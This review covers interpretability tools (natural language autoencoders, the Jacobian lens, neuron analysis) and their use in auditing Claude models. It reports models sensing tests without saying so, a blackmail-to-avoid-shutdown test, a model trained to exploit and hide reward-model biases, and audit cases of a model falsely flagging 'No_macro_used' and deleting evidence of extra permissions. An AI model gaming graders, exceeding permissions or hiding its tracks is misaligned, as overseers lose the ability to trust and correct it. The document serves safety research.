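An NLA consists of two modified copies of the subject model. The first, the verbalizer, takes a vector from one layer of the subject's residual stream and writes an explanation of it. The second, the reconstructor, predicts the vector from the explanation alone. If the prediction is close, the explanation must have carried much of the vector's information.

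The verbalizer's prompt is always the same and asks for four or five snippets describing a vector. The team inserts the activation at one marked position in the prompt, replacing the token's usual vector. The verbalizer writes its explanation without seeing the text the subject was processing. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It processes the explanation, and a learned linear map with an offset converts its activation at the last token into the rebuilt vector.

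The loss is the squared distance between the original vector $h$ and the rebuilt vector $\hat{h}$. With both scaled to length 1 and an angle $\theta$ between them, it is

$$\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2 = 2(1 - \cos\theta)$$

The team reports the fraction of variance explained. For example, a cosine of 0.88 gives a loss of 0.24. If always guessing the average activation gives a loss of 0.80, the fraction is $1 - 0.24/0.80 = 0.7$.

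Plain copies of the model can't do these jobs. The verbalizer, for example, writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The team therefore gave both copies a warm start. For each of many snippets of text, they asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. They then fine-tuned the verbalizer to produce Claude's list from the subject's activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the list. This gave a fraction of about 0.3 to 0.4.

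The main training improves both copies together. The reconstructor learns in the ordinary way, by adjusting its parameters to reduce its error on each explanation. The team trained the verbalizer with reinforcement learning because its output is a series of discrete word choices, and gradients can't pass back through those choices to its parameters. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each one, and training makes the explanations that led to better reconstructions more likely. The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached 0.6 to 0.8.

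### Why the text stays readable

The loss doesn't require readable English, so the two copies could end up using a code that only they can use. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs drifted into garbled text while their reconstruction scores rose. The warm start gives the verbalizer a readable initial style, and a penalty during reinforcement learning discourages it from straying far from that style.

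Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The reconstruction scores fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text. But writing quality declined steadily during training, and the team thinks enough further training would probably produce a code.

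The verbalizer could also repeat the subject's input word for word instead of explaining the activation. Its explanations sometimes quote the input, but they are shorter than the training texts, so they can't repeat all of it.

### Editing an explanation to change what Claude does

The team returned to the couplet about the carrot and the starving rabbit with Opus 4.6. The explanation of Claude's activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation, then ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two rebuilt vectors to the original activation changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it did work on Haiku 3.5 at the layer where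 earlier work had located the planning.

In a second experiment, the team steered Claude without naming the desired output. A system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd one. Claude usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the team edited the explanations so that even numbers were penalized and steered Claude with the difference vector, it gave odd numbers more often. The team takes this as evidence that the explanation had captured a belief behind the choice. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) offers a weaker reading, that the added vector simply works like a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these readings. Small changes to the prompt also altered the original behavior, which didn't seem to replicate through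 Anthropic's public interface.

### How often Claude recognizes a test

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well because it has recognized the test. Claude sometimes writes that it suspects it is being tested, but it could also represent that suspicion internally without writing it. In a simulation where Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, one explanation of Claude's activations contained the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although Claude had not written anything like that.

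To measure this, the team picked 50 random tokens from Claude's responses in each transcript and had the verbalizer explain the activation at each one. A second model graded the explanations, and the team counted Claude as aware in a transcript if at least one of the 50 explanations referred to a test. Two researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives the main figures for Opus 4.6. In tests for destructive actions while coding, the explanations showed signs that Claude was aware of being tested 16% of the time, though Claude never mentioned it. They showed such signs on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in under 1% of real conversations on claude.ai. In the technical paper, the rate exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten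 Claude never voiced any suspicion.

These percentages depend on how many tokens the team sampled. If each token independently had about a 0.6% chance of being flagged, sampling 50 tokens would give the 26% for SWE-bench, and sampling 100 would give 45%. Flags in a real transcript probably cluster, so the difference would be smaller, but 26% still isn't the share of problems on which Claude "believed" anything. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their rule arbitrary and recommend using the measure only for comparisons. The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it gave a lower rate than Claude's written statements did, partly because those statements took up only a small part of a long response.

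The comparisons came out as expected. Steering Claude toward a representation of being tested raised the measured rate on all six evaluations the team tried, and steering away from it lowered the rate. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. But Šekrst and Geld point out that a representation of artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond the same way. One of the team's examples of an aware explanation, "Consistent with swebench task format", could describe a recognized format without any suspicion of being tested. The experiments are good evidence that Opus 4.6 represents some difference between tests and real use, but weaker evidence that this representation is a belief about being tested.

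### Finding a planted motive

The team also tested whether NLAs help an auditor find out why a model misbehaves. They used a version of Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive. Its training text included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, which score AI answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so.

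The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could question the model and, in some runs, use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. To win, the auditor had to establish in its report that the model knew about these biases as a documented phenomenon, rather than just list odd behaviors.

Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, while agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent prompted the model into one of its odd behaviors and then found an explanation that identified it as a known reward-model bias. The SAE had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea connecting them. The team had trained both tools on generic text, which probably contained too few examples for the SAE to learn a feature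 for that idea, whereas an NLA doesn't need a separate feature for each concept.

The auditor still failed in at least 85% of runs, and it had help that a real auditor might lack. The team read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from an NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model included particular biases but not the underlying motive. The team had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals. Agents that could search only the first stage of the training data did well without an NLA, because a query such as "reward model" led them almost straight to the planted documents, and adding an NLA didn't help them.

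### Audits before release

Anthropic used NLAs on Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA explanations mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, even where nothing in the prompt suggested it. The researchers suspected that some training data paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

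The audit of Claude Mythos Preview turned up more worrying cases. In one, the model was told to complete a task without macros but used one anyway, and added a variable named "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The explanations described this as a way to mislead a grader. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes another case, in which an early version found a way to gain extra permissions on a computer and then deleted the evidence. The explanations described the deletion as an attempt to avoid detection. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers also used NLAs to find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned.

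Demand for tools that translate activations into text is growing as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to understand models completely to work that can help with safety within 18 months.

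### Invented details and borrowed knowledge

The explanations often contain false statements about the text Claude was processing. Given a passage on Korean history, for example, the Opus 4.6 verbalizer named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a single true claim from an explanation usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Longer training didn't reduce the rate of false claims.

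A researcher can check those claims by rereading the text, but nobody has a similar record of what Claude was "thinking", which is what the most valuable explanations describe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm important findings by other means.

The verbalizer may also add its own knowledge. If an activation represented only Texas and the idea of a capital, a language model could easily add "Austin", and a reader would wrongly conclude that Claude had already worked out the answer. The team argues that this is less likely than if they asked Claude about the whole conversation, because the verbalizer gets only one activation. They also found that SAE features generally supported the explanations. Neither point rules the problem out. In the auditing game, the verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its own parameters contained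 traces of the invented Oxford study. This may not matter to an auditor, since that knowledge still came from the model under investigation, but it does matter for any claim about what the model represented at a particular moment.

Better evidence comes from *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which applied a verbalizer to fine-tuned models that each concealed a different secret word. The verbalizer had been trained only on the original model, so it couldn't have learned the words in training. When three of these models processed the same text, the verbalizer gave three different answers, so the difference must have come from the activations.

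### Good reconstructions can come from false explanations

Šekrst and Geld argue that a text can identify an activation without describing it correctly. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a version of this. If a verbalizer always wrote "rewarded" for penalties and "penalized" for rewards, and the reconstructor swapped the words back, every reconstruction score would stay the same, but a human reader would mistake penalties for rewards and vice versa. Denamganaï also cites an experiment that warm-started an NLA on deliberately implausible text. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal NLA, but a judge rated about a tenth as many of its claims plausible.

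To measure how much a reader can learn from NLA explanations, Denamganaï tested the NLAs that Anthropic had released for two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each of about 95 real conversations per model, a language model wrote a short true account and several false ones that changed one or two claims. A judge then ranked the accounts. On a scale where 0% means no better than using evidence from the wrong conversation and 100% means a perfect ranking, the judge scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma when given the explanation, and 92% to 100% when given the conversation itself. The explanations were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from, with scores of 58% to 74% for Qwen. A reconstructor from an unrelated NLA interpreted Qwen's explanations as well as Qwen's own reconstructor did, so a private code doesn't explain the poor rankings.

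Both models are far smaller than Opus 4.6, and it is easy to beat an NLA on questions about a transcript by reading the transcript. The harder question was whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the NLA's explanations never mentioned the hint.

Bazzani and Mossing obtained more encouraging results when they asked Qwen3-8B to infer a writer's native language, a blogger's age or the period of a book. For almost every wording of the question, the model did better when given explanations of its own activations than when given the text itself, so the explanations contained information that the model had encoded but couldn't readily report.

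Scores on all the tests improved sharply in the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, the explanations got worse at revealing the period of a book or how the model had solved a math problem, although the reconstructions kept improving. The verbalizer has limited space, so it may drop information useful to an auditor in favor of details that help rebuild the vector. Rewarding true claims and penalizing false ones in a final 50 rounds made the explanations substantially more accurate. Using these rewards and penalties from the beginning mainly made the explanations vaguer.

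### What an explanation leaves out

An explanation describes what an activation contains at one layer and one token. It doesn't show which earlier activations produced that content or how later layers use it. In one audit, a rigged tool returned 492 as the answer to a sum, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had calculated 491 beforehand. The researchers needed an attribution graph to show that features for a number ending in 91 were active before the tool ran, and that the model attended to this earlier answer more strongly than to the tool's result.

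The verbalizer is itself a language model that nobody fully understands, so a researcher can't tell which part of the activation led to a given sentence. With an SAE or a linear probe, the calculation from activation to result is simple enough to inspect.

### Other models trained to read activations

Slava Chalnev independently developed nearly the same method as Anthropic. Activation oracles, which Karvonen and colleagues introduced in late 2025, answer specific questions about an activation, such as what language a text is in. They learn from examples with known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their own oracles' scores by about 10%, and that a question can prompt a plausible guess. In Denamganaï's ranking test, an oracle's answers scored 19%, still far below the transcript. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) has the narrower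 aim of picking out concepts that take several tokens to name. It does this by comparing an activation with directions for candidate phrases.

### The cost of two extra language models

For a single layer of Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 H100s, or 576 H100-hours, excluding the warm start. It raised the fraction of variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71. Training on all 62 layers would take about 36,000 H100-hours if each needed the same compute. That may be unnecessary, because *Exploring generalization in NLAs* reports that a few verbalizers spread through a 28-layer network could cover most of the other layers.

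Training takes more compute for larger subject models because the verbalizer and the reconstructor are both copies of the subject. For every training example, the verbalizer writes an explanation token by token, the reconstructor processes it, and training works backward through both. Each step takes compute roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. *NLA Models*, a collection posted by kitft, includes a pair with 27 and 19 billion parameters for Gemma 3 27B, and one with 71 and 47 billion for Llama 3.3 70B. The same number of explanations would therefore take about 2.6 times as much compute for Llama. The chips must also hold both models in memory, along with the extra numbers that training keeps for each parameter. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that training may take a prohibitive amount of compute for the largest models. Each further improvement in reconstruction also takes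 more training than the last, since the fraction of variance explained grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. If going from 100 steps to 1,000 added 0.1, the next 0.1 would take another 9,000 steps.

Running a trained NLA also takes a lot of compute. The verbalizer is as large as the subject and writes about 500 tokens per activation, so explaining one token takes around 500 times as much compute as the subject used to process it. A transcript of 10,000 tokens would need 5 million tokens of explanation. The team considers much longer transcripts impractical, and ruled out running the NLA on every token while a model is in training.

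Several shortcuts reduce the computing resources needed. In *Gemma-4-26B-A4B NLA*, the developer ceselder trained the verbalizer and reconstructor as small sets of added parameters on top of a fixed model, which saves memory but still requires running the large model. An auditor can also reuse an NLA on lightly fine-tuned versions of the model it was trained on. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that the NLA reconstructs their activations almost as well as the original model's.

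Bazzani and Mossing instead averaged the activations over as many as 256 tokens and had the verbalizer explain the average. This worked well for detecting when Qwen3-8B had made up a fact, provided the averaged span was no longer than the made-up passage. It worked badly for finding a secret word, because the word was much easier to read from the activations at the start of the model's answer than anywhere else, and averaging diluted that signal.

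## Reading unspoken concepts with the Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). It gives a ranked list of single tokens that an activation makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later in the text. The J-lens adds only one matrix per layer and trains no second network, while a natural language autoencoder adds two language models to the one under study to produce a written explanation.

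### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The J-lens refines the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A transformer turns its final residual-stream vector into token scores by rescaling it and multiplying it by a fixed unembedding matrix, $W_U$. The logit lens applies the same steps to a vector from an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there. Since layers only add to the residual stream, the earlier vector often already gives sensible words high scores.

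The logit lens works less well the further a layer is from the output, because a model may represent the same feature by different directions at different depths. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for the BLOOM and GPT-Neo models. The paper's alternative, the tuned lens, trains a linear map for each layer to match the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tends to show the final answer instead of the intermediate steps. On a question where Claude had to think of "Mars" before it could answer "red", the tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the network.

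The J-lens measures how the layers are related instead of training a map to predict the output:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final vector at the same token or a later one. The derivative, called a Jacobian, is a table of how much each number in the final vector changes when each number in the earlier vector changes slightly. The team averaged it over token positions in 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the J-lens would be the same as the logit lens.

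For example, suppose the residual stream has two numbers. On average, raising the first by 0.01 at some middle layer raises the second number of the final vector by 0.02, and raising the second by 0.01 at that layer raises the first number of the final vector by 0.01. The J-lens then carries the activation (3, 0.5) forward to (0.5, 6). If the unembedding matrix scores "web" by the first number and "spider" by the second, the J-lens ranks "spider" first, while the logit lens ranks "web" first.

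Averaging over many texts removes how the model used a concept in any one text and keeps its general tendency to output the word. Including later tokens also matters, as Neel Nanda explains in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of commentaries that Anthropic invited and published. A model that reads "Michael Jordan" retrieves "basketball" before it is clear whether the text will be about sport. "Basketball" is an unlikely next word but a plausible later one, so a lens based only on the next word can easily miss it.

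### Changing a spider into an ant

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". In the middle layers, the J-lens lists "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

To test whether Claude used the concept "spider", Gurnee and colleagues swapped it for "ant". At each layer, every token has a J-lens vector, the direction that makes Claude more likely to say that token. The team measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" vectors the activation contained, exchanged the two amounts and left the rest unchanged. Claude then answered "6".

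On 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answers, which suggests that Claude uses the concept before it has computed the answer. If the "ant" direction simply overlapped with the direction for "6", so that the swap inserted the answer directly, both kinds of swap should work at the same depth.

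The lens also revealed longer sequences of steps. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it showed 21, then 42, and finally 49 in Opus 4.5's later layers. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," it listed "fight" as the planned rhyme. When the team replaced "fight" with "light", Sonnet 4.5 changed its ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned word influenced the word before it. This supports the earlier finding from attribution graphs that Claude plans rhymes.

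The J-lens picks out only a small part of each activation. Combinations of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, make up what the team calls the J-space, which never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in Claude's activations. For each intermediate concept, the researchers averaged activations from prompts that implied it to get a concept vector. They split each vector into a part inside the J-space, with 10–15% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as predicted on 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they also held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%. This is strong evidence that the lens finds directions Claude computes with, because the team derived the concept vectors without it.

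### Testing for a global workspace

According to the global workspace theory of human consciousness, most of the brain's processing is automatic and separate, but a small amount of information enters a shared workspace. A person can talk about that information, reason with it and use it for almost any task. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the J-space has similar properties.

The team first tested whether Claude could report what was in its J-space. They asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. The lens listed "Soccer" just before Claude said it, and replacing "Soccer" with "Rugby" changed the answer. Some effect like this is almost guaranteed, because the J-lens selects directions by their influence on what the model says. A more informative test used vectors that the team derived from prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by a concept. The J-space part held only 6–7% of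 each vector's variance, but swapping it moved the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest of the vector did this in only 5%.

Claude can also put concepts in the J-space when asked. While it copied a sentence about an old painting, the team told it to concentrate on citrus fruits, and the lens listed "orange". When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared, followed by "seven" in later layers. A concept appeared in the J-space about as often when they told Claude not to think about it as when they merely mentioned it.

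The team also tested flexible use, meaning whether many different computations can use the same representation. They replaced Claude's representation of "France" with that of "China" on prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and Claude gave the right answer for China each time. They then tried 192 swaps covering 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. Only 76 worked at normal strength, and 101 worked at double strength. Swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 cases, but swaps between numbers never worked at normal strength. Most failures occurred when the original concept was already weak in the lens. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the J-lens vectors for number words may not match Claude's own directions for them.

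In the experiments on selective processing, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the team swapped its internal representation of "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question that followed. Claude then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it could detect a French sentence inserted into the text. The same pattern held across eight passages.

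A similar test used the number of characters in a line. Claude needs this number to break lines at the right width, but the lens did not show it while Claude was continuing a text. When the team asked Claude for the line's length, numbers appeared in the lens, and replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not change where Claude broke its lines.

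The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token across a range of layers, except those for words Claude was about to say. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to near zero. Claude could still classify the sentiment of a text, extract answers from a passage and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But it became worse than an unmodified Haiku 4.5 at analogies, translation and summaries. Its performance on math problems fell much less when it wrote out its reasoning, presumably because it could keep the intermediate results in the text.

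These results fit a division between flexible and automatic processing, but the team chose tasks where that division seemed clear. They have no way to predict whether a new task will need the J-space.

The paper takes no position on whether Claude has subjective experience. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, see close functional parallels but urge caution. Patrick Butlin and three other researchers write that the results should modestly raise our estimate of the chance that language models are conscious.

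### Looking for hidden motives

The lens may be most useful for finding thoughts a model doesn't write down. In the blackmail test described earlier, the lens listed "fake" and "fictional" as Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the prompt. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for these and similar words, the share of responses in which Claude said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 of 180 to 13 of 180. Claude still refused in most cases, so its good behavior didn't depend only on recognizing the test.

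Nanda thinks this experiment is harder to interpret than the swaps. Removing the directions for words like "test" makes Claude less likely to write those words, and not writing that it is being tested may be enough to change how Claude behaves. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an unspoken belief was restraining Claude.

The team also studied a model that, like the one in the earlier auditing test, was trained to exploit biases in reward models. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the Jacobian lens even on unrelated questions, such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never in a comparison model without this training. Neither word appeared in the logit lens. Nanda was impressed, but pointed out that this kind of training can keep its narrow subject active in the model all the time, so a motive that arose naturally might be harder to find.

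An AI auditor using the J-lens did about as well as one using natural language autoencoders in four of six cases, but much worse in the other two.

### Replications on open models

Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, fitted a J-lens to the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 sequences instead of 1,000. Swaps had only a weak effect on what the model reported, and instructions to think about a concept had a moderate effect. They also replicated the results of tests in which the model had to translate or to recognize a misspelled word.

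The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which Nanda thinks may be because the team made a mistake or because Qwen is a weaker model. The results on the two-step questions were ambiguous. Swapping the intermediate concept worked, but swapping the answer always worked better. The directions for "France" and "Paris" may therefore be so closely related that changing one changes the other, without the model using France as a step. The Claude experiments had ruled out this explanation. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, and still considers the evidence for a shared working memory in Claude overwhelming.

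When Neuronpedia gave a Qwen model the question about legs, "spiders" appeared at the top of the lens's output. Neuronpedia also hosts ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest of which is Llama 70B, and warns that swaps easily overshoot in smaller models. Another independent replication reproduced five of the six main findings on four Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, most clearly on the largest model.

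The older logit lens did better than the J-lens on much smaller models. An independent experimenter fitted J-lenses to GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, which have 124 million and 355 million parameters, and compared how highly each lens ranked the token that the model predicted next. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. Fitting the small model's J-lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 made almost no difference.

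This comparison doesn't test what the J-lens is mainly for. In Anthropic's tests on Claude, the J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since they want the lens to reveal steps that come before the output. But the J-lens also did worse on GPT-2 at predicting tokens up to five places ahead, where including later tokens should have helped.

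GPT-2 may be part of the reason. The logit lens works unusually well on it, and a few coordinates of its residual stream take extremely large values, which can distort an average. Leaving out the first tokens of each sequence improved the J-lens's typical ranking in early layers about 20-fold, but the logit lens still did better. In a separate study of GPT-2 medium, an engineer found that the J-lens gave too much weight to grammar and punctuation. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to $J_\ell$ reduced the problem and put the J-lens slightly ahead of the logit lens at layer 12. Since the identity matrix alone gives the logit lens, this correction mixes the two lenses.

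Neither GPT-2 test covered unspoken intermediate steps, and models this small may rarely take them. The results therefore don't refute the findings on Claude, but anyone who fits a lens to a new model should test it on questions whose intermediate steps are known.

### The cost of fitting and running the lens

To fit the lens, a researcher runs the model forward on each sequence and then backward once for every coordinate of the residual stream. Each backward pass gives one row of $J_\ell$ for every layer $\ell$. The number of backward passes is therefore the number of sequences multiplied by the width of the residual stream.

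Qwen 3.6 27B has a width of 5,120, so 25 sequences take 128,000 backward passes. A backward pass that doesn't update the parameters takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, for a total of about $9 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP. One H100 at 40% of its peak speed would take just under 40 minutes. Anthropic's full 1,000 sequences would take about 25 hours, compared with 576 hours for the main training of a natural language autoencoder on one layer of a similar-sized model.

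Most of those sequences are unnecessary. On Sonnet 4.5, a J-lens fitted on ten sequences beat both older lenses at finding intermediate concepts. Nanda reports fitting a J-lens to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight H200 chips, using four sequences, though the team didn't check that lens thoroughly. A public collection, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, includes J-lenses for models with up to 122 billion parameters.

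Running the lens takes one multiplication by $J_\ell$ and one by the unembedding matrix. The second takes far more compute because it scores every token in the vocabulary. The engineer who studied GPT-2 medium calculated that reading one layer this way adds about 17% to the compute for each token the model generates. Monitoring only a short list of words adds very little compute, since each word needs just one dot product with its J-lens vector. For 1,000 words at five layers, the extra compute was less than 2%. By the same arithmetic, it would be under 0.1% for a hypothetical model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192.

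This kind of monitor has to use the raw scores. The softmax makes the scores on the list add up to 1, so some word on a list of violent words would always seem likely, even when the user had asked about the weather.

### What the lens can't show

A J-lens has one vector per token, so it can miss concepts that take several tokens to name. In the blackmail test, for example, it listed only "black". Gurnee and colleagues made a version for about 12,700 whole words by averaging activations just before each word would appear. This version found "blackmail", but it needs a few hundred forward passes per word and sometimes skips to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

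The list also doesn't show how the concepts are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear together whether Claude was counting a spider's legs or reading about eight spiders. In the first third of the network, the lists are mostly noise, and the team doesn't know whether those layers contain no reportable concepts or the lens fails to read them. The absence of a worrying word isn't reassuring either, because the experiments on Spanish and line lengths show that Claude can use information without relying on the J-space. A model that had practiced a harmful behavior enough might carry it out without using the J-space.

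Nanda distinguishes between finding the variables in a computation and finding the algorithm that produces them. The J-lens mainly finds variables. It can show that Claude reached 21 and then 42, but not how the model added or multiplied, or which neurons and attention heads took part. Gurnee and colleagues haven't identified what causes a concept to enter the J-space.

Nanda's team found one possible exception. On ambiguous sentences, such as the pun "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat," their lens for Qwen listed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean". These tokens may represent an operation the model is about to carry out. When the team steered Qwen away from them, it missed the joke and listed the health benefits of eggs. The team chose this example by hand and calls the work preliminary. Even if the finding holds up, it would show only which operation Qwen had selected. A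 researcher would still have to trace the circuit to learn how Qwen carries it out.

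## Goodfire's evidence that single neurons can be understood

The J-lens doesn't show which neurons put a concept such as "spider" into Claude's activations. Most researchers had switched from reading neurons to training dictionaries, but in October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the switch was a mistake. Cammarata had contributed to it by helping write *Zoom In* and by starting a 2023 project at OpenAI to explain neurons automatically.

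Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis. A month later, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported measurements on a large language model. Its five authors, including Cammarata, all work at Goodfire. If they are right, researchers can study a network's neurons without first training a second network to untangle them, though they still need compute to describe each neuron.

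### Two old examples, re-examined

Two examples from InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier, did a lot to convince the field that neurons mix unrelated concepts. One was a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The other was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature in one layer seemed to spread over a set of dog neurons in the next. They interpreted this as superposition, with the network storing the car feature in the dog neurons, where later neurons could recover it.

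Researchers at the time worked out what a neuron detected partly by feature visualization, in which a program adjusts an image until it activates the neuron as strongly as possible. Cammarata now thinks this method misled them, according to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an account of the essay by the Chinese technology site 雷峰网. The training photographs included many cats and dogs, so the program tended to add whiskers and fur even when the neuron detected something more general.

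Cammarata's team changed the program so that it activates the network along the same paths as real photographs do, and they also looked for the images that suppress a neuron most. On this evidence, the cat-and-car neuron detects a pointed V shape. Fox faces, flames and the spray from a fireboat activate it too, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. The V-shape explanation is better supported than a plausible label for cats and cars alone would be, because it also covers images that nobody had in mind when the puzzle first came up.

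The team traced gradients and cut connections to study the dog neurons, and concluded that they detect an object that faces the camera and has two symmetrical sides. A car seen from the front fits that description, so its signal passes through these neurons to later circuits for both cars and dogs. The superposition reading also requires a later neuron that recovers "car" from the hidden combination, and Cammarata writes that nothing in the network does this. Cammarata never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published example.

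The field has therefore lost its two best-known examples of superposition in a real vision model. The theory is also based on experiments with small networks, and researchers don't yet know how often large networks meet the same conditions.

### A vision model with a readable last layer

Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata blames the architecture, which overloaded the later layers, and weak tools, which made the results look even worse. Designers have since found ways to help deep layers learn. In a model with these improvements but the same size and training data as InceptionV1, Cammarata found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

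DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), another Chinese account, identifies the improved model as ConvNeXt, not the original InceptionV1 with better pictures. ConvNeXt is a modern design with residual connections, which let a layer add to what earlier layers computed instead of replacing it. When Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 design, its deep layers came out messy again, so the "already clean" claim is about modern networks. It isn't obvious how far the same explanation carries over to language models, because transformers had residual connections from the start. GPT-2 had them too, and OpenAI could hardly explain its neurons in 2023.

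Cammarata also trained versions of the vision model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. In the smaller ones, a single neuron might respond to every kind of car. In the larger ones, several neurons each responded to a specific kind. If the superposition account is right, a network with too few neurons should at some point start to mix cars with unrelated things in the same neuron.

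Cammarata shrank one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Signals can't bypass this layer, so they all had to pass through the ten neurons. 雷峰网 reports that all ten were interpretable, though they responded to broader features than before. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others took over detecting a range of round shapes.

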